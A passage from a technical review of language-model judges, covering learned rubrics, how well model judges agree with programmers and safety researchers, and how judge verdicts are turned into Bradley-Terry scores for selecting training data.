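| … and guidance for each type of task (full method) | 66.3% |
| Direct judge with all the guidance, no criteria | 64.4% |

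Because ties count, always answering A would score 45%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

On this test, telling the judge what people care about helped more than making it compare the programs criterion by criterion. Guidance alone (last row) gained the direct judge four points, compared with 5.9 for the full method, and it used one longer prompt instead of a series of calls. Criteria without guidance gained only 1.8 points, or about 68 pairs.

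The result was different on WebDevJudge, a set of web development tasks. Guidance from BigCodeReward raised the direct judge's score from 65.0% to 67.7%. Criteria without guidance reached 68.0%, and adding the guidance raised that to 68.7%. The guidance still helped on new data, but much less when the judge was already using criteria.

Some of the guidance is crude. Its main point is that people value correct, attractive output over tidy or efficient code. The section on diagrams includes an instruction to check for smooth animations, which seems to have been carried over from the section on games. The prompt with task-specific guidance still scored 1.4 points higher than one with those sections left blank.

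*CriterAlign*'s worked example shows why a correct verdict can be weak evidence that the criteria behind it are sound. A user wants a program that displays Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The direct judge chose program A for its simplicity. The full method correctly chose program B, citing its coloured output and handling of edge cells, but it also credited B with letting users adjust the size while the program runs, which neither program allows.

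None of the criteria reported in the example covers the main problem with program A, which is that it doesn't implement Rule 30. Three of its eight cases are wrong, and from a single starting cell it prints a diagonal line. Program B implements the rule correctly and is clearly better. More examples of human preferences may not help the judge catch this kind of bug, because it has to check the code to find it.

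### Training a model to write rubrics

Preference pairs can also train the model that writes the criteria. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a model a request and several answers ranked by preference, and ask for a rubric that explains the ranking. The rubric contains hard rules, such as a word limit, and broader principles, such as original language. They discard the example if the model can't pick the preferred answer using the rubric.

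Liu and colleagues then train two copies of the small open model Qwen3-8B on the remaining examples, one to write a rubric from the request alone and the other to judge with it. Together they averaged 70.1% across a range of benchmarks, compared with 57.7% when the untrained model did both jobs. On HelpSteer3, where the labels come from people, the gain was smaller, from 60.8% to 67.0%.

It is unclear how much of this comes from better rubrics, because the researchers also trained the judge. Larger models without that training did slightly better. With GPT-4.1 mini writing the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judging, the average was 71.3%, compared with 64.9% for direct judging. Training may mainly help a small model catch up.

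It can also fail on harder pairs. Sun and colleagues tested Rubric-ARM, a later system that also trains both a rubric writer and a judge, on RubricBench, where it scored 48.6%. GPT-OSS 120B scored 52.0% when it judged with Rubric-ARM's rubrics, seven points lower than with rubrics it wrote itself.

### How many pairs are enough?

The number of pairs used to find criteria varies by a factor of more than a thousand:

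| Method | Pairs | What the pairs determine |
|---|---|---|
| CritiQ Flow | 25 to 30 | Which criteria to keep, and their wording |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 65 | A short list of principles |
| *CriterAlign* | About 950 | Guidance on the judge's priorities |
| PReMISE | 1,000 | Which criteria to keep |
| Support Vector Rubrics | About 35,000 | The criteria, their weights and when they apply |

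None of these studies measures agreement across a full range of sample sizes, but a rough calculation explains some of the variation. Suppose raters prefer the text that does better on a criterion 60% of the time. Distinguishing this from a coin flip takes about 100 pairs, since the margin of error is then about ten points. If they prefer that text only 55% of the time, it takes nearly 400 pairs. If the criterion applies to only one request in ten, each case requires ten times as many pairs.

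A few dozen pairs can reveal a strong, general preference, such as for teaching material over configuration files, but not how much weight to give a rare safety criterion. For rare but important cases, asking an expert to write the criterion may be easier than waiting for enough examples.

### Whose preferences?

Some preference data doesn't come from people. UltraFeedback, a collection used in both *PReMISE* and *OpenRubrics*, contains judgments from GPT-4. Liu and colleagues used two reward models to rank answers for their science and medical examples, and automatic checks for some instruction-following examples. A rubric learned from these labels may mostly reproduce another model's preferences.

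Even when humans vote, a model usually supplies the reasons for their choices. In *CriterAlign*, it guesses them from the votes, and in Support Vector Rubrics, GPT-OSS proposes criteria that fit the human choice. If someone chose a program because it ran, but it was also better formatted, the model may credit the formatting. This could be why 118 of the 159 code criteria that Sun and colleagues learned concern format, such as whether the code is in a marked block. But the raters may also have cared about format, and we can't tell from the votes alone which explanation is right. Asking raters for a short reason with each vote would help.

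The raters may also want different things from the people who will use the judge. *CriterAlign*'s guidance favours good-looking output, which suits someone trying out a web page but not a team that has to maintain the code for years. Findeis and colleagues designed their method partly to expose such biases, and also applied it to individual users and demographic groups. Because the principles are in plain language, a developer can read them and delete any that reward the wrong thing. Deleting them may lower agreement with the original raters even if it makes the judge more useful.

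## How well do model judges agree with programmers and experts?

In most preference studies, raters compare texts because a researcher asked them to. Programmers also make such comparisons as they work, because some coding assistants show two suggestions from different models and let them insert the one they prefer. These choices show what people pick when they need the code, but each comes from one person, who gives no reason and may know things about the project that a model judge can't see.

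In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on about 500 of these choices in each of three settings, using a method they call TRACE. Each pair consists of two answers to the same request, which in code completion is only the surrounding file.

| Setting | What the user chose between | Typical (median) difference between the two |
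|---|---|---|
| Completion | Two ways to fill a gap in a file | 5 lines |
| Editing | Two rewrites of highlighted code, following a written instruction | 9 lines |
| Chat | Two chatbot replies that contain code | 123 lines |

Seven of the judges are general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Four are models that their developers trained to judge, and two are small reward models. All date from 2025 or earlier. The language models worked more or less as direct judges, since their prompts mention at most relevance, accuracy and style.

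### Stable verdicts and plain accuracy

Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Counting only the verdicts that stayed the same, the best judge in each setting agreed with users on 68.1% of completions, 56.1% of edits and 67.4% of chat replies. These rates are 6 to 18 percentage points above chance.

These figures leave out every pair on which the judge reversed its verdict. Plain accuracy, which covers all pairs, was 8 to 45 points lower for the language models. Atla Selene 1, the best judge on chat by the first measure, had a plain accuracy of 24.4%. Since a coin flip would score 50%, plain accuracy apparently counts a reversed verdict as wrong. If so, dividing plain accuracy by the first measure gives the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict was stable. The last column below shows what agreement would be if a coin toss decided the other pairs.

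| Setting and judge | Agreement, stable verdicts | Plain accuracy | Share stable | Agreement with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 55.6% | 82% | 65% |
| Completion, GPT-5 | 62.7% | 54.2% | 86% | 61% |
| Editing, Skywork Critic 70B | 56.1% | 32.0% | 57% | 54% |
| Editing, GPT-5 mini | 53.8% | 41.6% | 77% | 53% |
| Chat, Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 24.4% | 36% | 56% |
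| Chat, GPT-5 mini | 65.6% | 57.6% | 88% | 64% |

Atla Selene 1 leads on chat only because it gave so few stable verdicts. Over all pairs, GPT-5 mini would score about seven points higher. GPT-5 mini's figures are somewhat doubtful, though, because an appendix to the paper lists its plain accuracy on chat as 32.4% instead of 57.6%.

For the completion data, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases in which the user accepted the second suggestion, because people may accept the first without looking at the other. This probably improves the labels, but a judge that favours the first suggestion will then score below 50% in the original order. Position bias therefore explains the low figures whether or not reversals are counted as errors.

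GRM-Gemma-2B, a very small reward model that scores each answer separately, matched users on 60.8% of completions and 45.8% of edits. Its plain accuracy on completions was higher than that of any of the language models.

### Do programmers agree with each other?

Mittal and colleagues also had human annotators judge 30 examples per setting and compared the majority's choice with the original user's. The two choices matched on 83.3% of completions, 66.7% of edits and 70.0% of chat replies.

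Those are 25 of 30 examples for completions (Wilson interval 66% to 93%), 20 of 30 for edits (49% to 81%) and 21 of 30 for chat (52% to 83%). The interval for edits includes 50%, so it isn't clear that other programmers can predict a user's choice between two edits better than chance.

The paper reports that humans beat the best judge's plain accuracy by 22.5 points on completions, 15.9 on edits and 12.4 on chat. The edits figure doesn't match the paper's own results, which give 66.7 − 47.0 = 19.7. The leads shrink to about 15, 11 and 3 points when measured against stable verdicts, but that comparison unfairly favors the judges, because the annotators couldn't skip the pairs they found hard. People still seem to be clearly ahead on completions, but 30 examples are far too few to tell whether they are ahead on chat.

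### Which qualities judges weigh differently

An agreement rate doesn't show why a judge and a user disagree. TRACE looks for the reasons by generating criteria and estimating how much each one counts:

1. GPT-4o reads 90 pairs from each setting and lists ways in which the two answers differ.
2. Three engineers explain their own choices on 30 pairs, and a model turns their explanations into criteria and merges the two lists.
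3. GPT-5.1 marks which answer does better on each criterion. The mark s is 1 for answer B, −1 for answer A, and 0 if they are equal or if the verdict changes with the order.
4. A logistic regression finds the weights β that best predict the users' choices from these marks. A separate regression does the same for each judge.

Leaving out a constant, the regression assumes that

probability of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ βᵢsᵢ))

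Mittal and colleagues found that, in chat, model judges gave more credit than users did for explaining the code, and less for detail specific to the user's problem. To illustrate the first difference with invented weights, suppose two chat replies, A and B, differ only in that B explains its code at greater length. If users' weight for long explanations were −0.3, they would choose B 43% of the time, while a judge with a weight of 0.5 would choose it 62% of the time.

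With completions, judges gave more weight than users to whether the code followed the expected logic, and less to whether it was explicit. One user was writing a method that counts how many days in a row a stock price has stayed at or below its current level. One suggestion set the first day's value on a separate line, and the other handled every day in the same loop. The user chose the first, but five of the eight judges with stable verdicts preferred the second. Judges also undervalued explicit code in edits, perhaps because they mainly checked whether the edit followed the instruction.

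In total, users and the judges as a group differed significantly on eight criteria. Individual judges differed significantly from users in 35 comparisons. But with 13 judges and at least ten themes per setting, Mittal and colleagues made roughly 390 comparisons or more, and about 20 of those would pass a 5% test by chance.

The group results are more reliable, but they compare every judge's weight with the same human weight, which is estimated from about 500 choices. If that estimate is off, all 13 judges will seem to err in the same direction, and averaging over judges won't fix it. I expect the finding about long explanations to hold up, since many judges are known to prefer elaborate writing, but the finer distinctions need more data.

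Mittal and colleagues didn't test whether adding these weights to a judge's prompt would raise agreement. The guidance in *CriterAlign*, which also describes where a judge's priorities differ from people's, raised a direct judge's agreement by four points on a similar task.

### Criteria taken from finished research

Research plans are harder to judge than code, because nobody can run a plan and look at the output. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took their criteria from published papers. A model read each paper, described its research problem, and wrote 15 requirements for a good plan. A second model cut these to 10.

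One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. About half of the criteria restate requirements in the goal, such as full automation. The others, such as exploring a wide range of uses and knowing when to stop revising, are not in the goal, and a model that had seen only the goal might well have missed them.

The judge checks the plan against each criterion and against seven general guidelines, such as that the plan should be specific and have no overlooked flaws. A criterion counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of the guidelines, and the score is the share of criteria met. Goel and colleagues used these scores to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. They capped the length of the plans because longer plans tend to satisfy more criteria, and judges tend to prefer longer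 plans even when they don't.

Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the criteria. Their preference for the trained model's plans is indirect evidence that the judge tended to give better plans higher scores, since training on scores unrelated to quality shouldn't have produced plans that experts liked better.

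It doesn't show how well a judge can pick the better of two particular plans. Always choosing the trained model's plan would match the experts on 70% of goals, so a useful judge has to agree with them more often than that, not just more often than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

The 84% also comes from an easier test than the one in *RubricBench*, because experts may approve a criterion they wouldn't have thought to write. In *RubricBench*, people wrote their own lists, and the generated criteria often missed items on them. Criteria drawn from one paper can also penalise a good plan that solves the problem in another way. Still, papers are a promising source of criteria because they supply expert knowledge without the need for expert verdicts.

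### Which safety proposal is better?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested model judges on research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

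At first, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement across all the revised preferences was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and there were just 65 such comparisons.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with these labels 77% of the time. This estimate often compares one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's for the second, because different people had scored the two. The *TASTE* announcement reports 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

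Claude Fable 5 did best of 19 models, at 60%. The others were all within the range that guessing would produce. The 60% has a margin of error of ten points, and if all 19 judges simply guessed, the best of them would still reach 60% about two times in five. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some further evidence that it wasn't guessing. But these results all come from the same 92 pairs, built from only 50 proposals.

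Part of the problem was that the judges gave too much weight to the question behind a proposal. They had the same rubric as the researchers, with instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When both proposals answered the same question, the judges' explanations still relied on the question 42% of the time. Hiding it raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

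Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that score and the 60% come from the same setup, Fable 5 got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right, well below the nine expected by chance. This suggests that it consistently preferred the wrong thing rather than lacked knowledge.

Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. The explanations suggest this is because judges often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, then applied that as a rule of thumb. So human examples can teach a judge about the raters without teaching it much about research.

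One commenter on the announcement objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss their views. One author accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion, but argued that a reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a staged debate. Another commenter pointed out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. So experts can do better than 77%, and Fable 5 may be able to do better than 60%.

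### Why agreement is lower than on clear-cut pairs

CritiQ Flow agreed with its raters on 87% of document pairs, but the test included only pairs on which three people had given the same verdict. TRACE did not filter developers' choices this way, so they had to pick one completion even when the two differed by five lines and may have been almost equally good.

Judges also have less context than programmers, who know the team's conventions and the rest of the project. A judge sees part of one file, and some judges couldn't fit even that into their input. Atla Selene 1's plain accuracy on completions was 47% when the whole prompt fitted and 18% when Mittal and colleagues had to cut it, although long files may be harder to judge anyway.

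Using labels from a single user also lowers agreement, and the simple model of rater error used earlier for MT-Bench gives a rough estimate of how much. If three annotators and the user each pick the better answer with probability q, a 70% match between the user and the annotators' majority implies a q of about 0.77. A perfect judge would then agree with chat users about 77% of the time. The limit would be about 75% for edits and 87% for completions.

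Under the same assumptions, a judge that picks the better answer with probability x agrees with users at a rate of xq + (1 − x)(1 − q). The best stable agreement rate is 67.4% on chat, which implies an x of about 0.82, and 56.1% on edits, which implies only 0.62. Noisy labels could therefore explain most of the shortfall on chat but not on edits. Each q is based on 30 examples, so these values of x are more illustrations than estimates.

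The model also treats every disagreement as a mistake, but experts often disagree for good reasons. Baig and colleagues classified the causes of disagreement using recordings of the researchers' discussions. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading would fix the first two causes. For the other two, someone has to specify whose view the judge should predict.

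### Being right and being preferred

Some tests, such as CodeJudgeBench, use labels that record correctness rather than taste, so a judge that disagrees with a label is wrong. In TRACE, which compares judges with users, a judge may disagree because it found a bug that the user missed.

A judge that is good at identifying correct answers isn't necessarily good at predicting people's preferences, or the reverse. Skywork Critic scored 93.3% on RewardBench but only 47.6% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where one answer is correct. On developers' completions, its stable verdicts matched 63% of choices, one of the better results. Similarly, in mathematics, a judge that finds every error in a proof still might not pick the page people would rather learn from, which is closer to what CritiQ's math raters had to decide.

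For research, the outcome of an experiment can serve as the label. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development. The models decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert using 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

This is consistent with the poor results on safety proposals, because Opus 5.5 wasn't among the models Baig and colleagues tested, and designing experiments with feedback is a different task from predicting which proposal an expert will like. But it does mean that a low score on *TASTE* is weak evidence of poor research judgment. Baig and colleagues didn't carry out the proposed experiments, so when a judge and the researchers disagree, their benchmark can't show which of them preferred the more fruitful project.

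## Can the judgments be turned into scores that select better training data?

A judge can compare a few hundred thousand pairs of documents, but a training collection may hold hundreds of millions. Developers therefore use the judgments to train a scorer that can rate each document on its own. Most scorers are based on the Bradley-Terry model, which was published in 1952.

### From verdicts to scores

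The model gives each text a score, s, and assumes that the chance of one text beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The logistic function converts the difference between two texts' scores into the probability that one beats the other. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and A wins 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, so a score is meaningful only relative to others from the same scorer. The model can account for a cycle in the verdicts, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, only as noise.

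*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses an equivalent form of the model, in which each text has a strength γ = e^s and A's chance of winning is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). In the example, that is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), again 73%. The paper's data come from 13,952 human comparisons of 1,271 arguments, enough to fit a separate score for each argument. But this method can't score a text that nobody has compared.

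A scorer can, because it is a small language model that calculates s from the text itself. In training, it scores both texts in a pair, and the formula turns the difference into a probability P that A wins. If the judge's confidence in A is p, the penalty is

−p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.80 and the scorer's is 0.73 because its two scores are 1 apart. The penalty is then 0.513. It would reach its minimum of 0.500 if the scores were 1.39 apart. Over many pairs, the scorer learns which features of a text the judge tends to prefer.

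### How well scorers copy the judge

Wettig and colleagues trained a scorer that matched over 93% of GPT-3.5-turbo's held-out verdicts on each of four criteria. That figure covers only pairs on which GPT-3.5-turbo preferred one text at least 75% of the time. These made up 67% to 75% of all pairs, depending on the criterion. On GitHub code, agreement on educational value was lower, at 88.8%.

Garrod and colleagues tested their scorers on 50,000 held-out pairs for each of six educational criteria. The better scorer matched GPT-4.1 mini's judgments 91.7% of the time on average. Adding training pairs for the smaller scorer brought large gains up to 200,000 pairs, but doubling that to 400,000 brought almost none.

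Both results measure agreement with a model judge, not with people. A scorer that matched every verdict would also copy the judge's consistent mistakes. For example, Wettig and colleagues found that some pages with high ratings for educational value were about schools and universities but didn't teach anything.

Guo and colleagues did test their scorers on human verdicts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each subject on 25,000 pairs that the judge had labelled by majority vote, then ran it on the same human preference pairs as the vote itself:

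| | Code | Math | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the judge | 89.33% | 84.57% | 88.06% | 87.32% |
| Scorer trained on those votes | 89.89% | 90.00% | 90.22% | 90.04% |

The scorers agreed with people more often than the votes they learned from did, but only by about eight pairs, half of them in math. The average gain of 2.7 points is smaller than its margin of error, which is about five points if the two methods' mistakes are unrelated.

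If the gain is real, the most likely reason is that the judge's random errors largely cancel out across 25,000 pairs, although Guo and colleagues didn't test this. The scorer also has no position bias. Repeating the vote several times in both orders would average out the judge's noise and show whether it could then match the scorer.

### Choosing documents by score

The simplest way to use the scores is to keep the highest-rated documents, but these may be too similar to one another. Wettig and colleagues, and later Guo and colleagues, instead drew documents at random with probabilities that rise with the score:

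p ∝ e^(s/τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how much a text's score affects its chance of being drawn. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the higher-scoring text is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at a temperature of 1, and 1.6 times as likely at 2. At temperatures near zero, the method picks only the top texts, and at very high temperatures it picks at random.

Garrod and colleagues instead kept a document only if it scored above the median on all three of factual accuracy, engagement and pedagogical structure. About 52 million of the 322 million documents passed, or 16.1%, compared with the 12.5% expected if the three scores were unrelated. Scoring the whole collection took about 2,300 GPU hours.

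In *Introspective X Training* (2026), a judge decides which of two documents would be more useful for training, with seven comparisons per document. The researchers fit Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts and divide the scores into five quality levels, which they use as labels in training.

### Results on web text

To test their selections, Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on 30 billion tokens. They measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better, and its average performance on ten tasks covering reading, common sense and knowledge.

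| Selected by | Perplexity, τ = 2 | Tasks, τ = 2 | Tasks, top documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.96 | 44.9% | – |
| Writing style | 8.90 | 45.0% | 43.4% |
| Facts and trivia | 8.91 | 46.2% | 45.8% |
| Educational value | 8.91 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Required expertise | 8.93 | 46.0% | 43.9% |
| Random choice, 50% more text | 8.46 | 46.8% | – |

Selecting for educational value raised the task average by 1.8 points, nearly as much as training on 50% more text. Selecting for writing style gave the lowest perplexity of the four criteria but almost no gain on the tasks. Taking only the top-scoring documents raised perplexity above 10.5 for every criterion, and only two criteria then had a better task average than random selection.

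Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. They trained two models on the same randomly chosen text, one in order of increasing expertise and the other in the reverse order. Both beat a model trained on that text in shuffled order, by 0.6 and 0.5 points. Perhaps any sorting helps, but half a point may also be ordinary variation between runs. If so, the 0.1-point gain from writing style is negligible, while the gain from educational value is probably real, especially since all ten tasks improved.

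Garrod and colleagues compared their selection with FineWeb-Edu, a harder baseline because it was already filtered for educational value. Training on their selection instead raised the average score over nine tasks from 38.1% to 39.0%. A version whose thresholds were accidentally set stricter for pedagogical structure and looser for the other two criteria reached 39.6%. Each figure comes from one training run. The gains were clearest on ARC and HellaSwag, and almost absent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

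### Results on code, math and logic

Guo and colleagues continued training an existing model on text chosen either at random or with their scorers.

| Test | Before training | Random text | Selected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 28.66% | 31.71% | 39.02% |
| MBPP (code) | 48.94% | 56.61% | 68.73% |
| GSM8K (math) | 27.60% | 28.51% | 32.22% |
| Average of three math tests | 22.70% | 22.19% | 26.04% |
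| Average of two logic tests | 32.66% | 30.06% | 34.36% |

Guo and colleagues almost certainly used the 3B model from Llama 3.2 as their base model. The preprint lists it as Llama-3.1-3B, but Meta released no model of that size in the 3.1 series. Their July 2025 conference abstract lists Llama 3.2, which does include a 3B model.

Training on the selected text gave better results on every test, but the size of the gains is uncertain. Guo and colleagues don't mention repeating any training runs. On HumanEval, the gain is 12 problems out of 164, or about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

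The MBPP score for selected text, 68.73%, may be a misprint. The paper's five other scores on MBPP and its stricter version, MBPP+, each correspond to a whole number of problems out of 378, but 68.73% does not. Solving 222 problems would give 58.73%. If that is the true score, the average gain on HumanEval and MBPP is 4.7 points, not the reported 9.7.

Random text is also a weak baseline in logic, because training on it made the model worse. The model trained on selected text scored 4.3 points higher than the one trained on random text, but only 1.7 points higher than the original model. In code, the raters' guidelines favoured solutions to algorithm problems, which resemble the tasks in HumanEval and MBPP. The selected text may therefore have helped partly because it was similar to the tests.

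The experiment doesn't show whether closer agreement with people produced better training text, because it compared the selected text only with randomly chosen text. Judgments based on educational value alone had matched the raters' on 85% of code pairs, and text selected with that criterion might have worked just as well.

### Does agreement with people predict useful training text?

A judge's agreement with people on a criterion doesn't reliably predict whether selecting text by that criterion will give better training data. In the tests by Wettig and colleagues, the judge agreed with the researchers more often on writing style than on facts and trivia. Yet selecting for facts and trivia raised task performance by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 for writing style.

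*DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for methods of selecting training text, measured how closely various filters matched human labels on 499 documents and compared this with the performance of models trained on the filtered text. The researchers concluded that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful documents.

The best filter in DataComp-LM was a simple classifier that looked for pages resembling either chatbot-style instructions or answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Models trained on the pages it selected averaged 41.0 on a set of standard tests, compared with 35.7 when the classifier looked for pages resembling Wikipedia.

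*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (Xing, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in code. The researchers trained a model on one file at a time and measured each file's influence, meaning how much it improved the model's predictions of solutions to programming problems. GPT-4o's ratings of educational value did not track this influence. The most useful files also differed between programming tasks, so no single ranking could suit every task. A file's effect after one training step may differ from its effect over a whole run, but selecting files by influence did improve the model's performance.

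One plausible explanation, given in the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), is that these scorers take no account of the model being trained. A clear introduction to loops may be excellent teaching material, but it adds little for a model that has already seen thousands of such introductions. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) reports that researchers typically validate such scorers on only one model and one subject.

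There is some evidence on the other side. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules*, had GPT-4 write 50 criteria for each subject, then chose ten whose scores overlapped little. On film reviews, pointwise scores based on criteria chosen this way were usually closer to human ratings than scores based on Wettig and colleagues' four criteria. The method also selected better training text:

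| Selected by | Math tests | Code tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 38.2% | 45.4% |
| Random choice | 38.2% | 38.7% |
| Wettig and colleagues' four criteria | 38.2% | 43.1% |
| Direct scoring, no criteria | 38.9% | 45.9% |
| Ten model-written criteria | 40.8% | 48.6% |

In this study, model-written criteria improved both training results and agreement with human raters. Writing the criteria required no human preference pairs, although people reviewed them. The researchers averaged three trials for the methods that involved random choices. But the human ratings covered different texts from those used in training, so the two improvements may have separate causes.

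Even a quality gain that judges agree on may not help with a particular use. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), four model judges and six human experts ranked four versions of a document collection in the same order, but the higher-ranked versions did not make a search system more accurate. The paper tested retrieval rather than training, but it also cites a 2025 replication in which few methods of selecting training data beat random choice.

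Guo and colleagues' own variants, which agreed with people on between 76% and 87% of pairs, would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train a scorer on each variant's verdicts, select the same amount of text with each scorer, and repeat the training runs. This would show whether the 11-point difference in agreement with people affects the resulting model.
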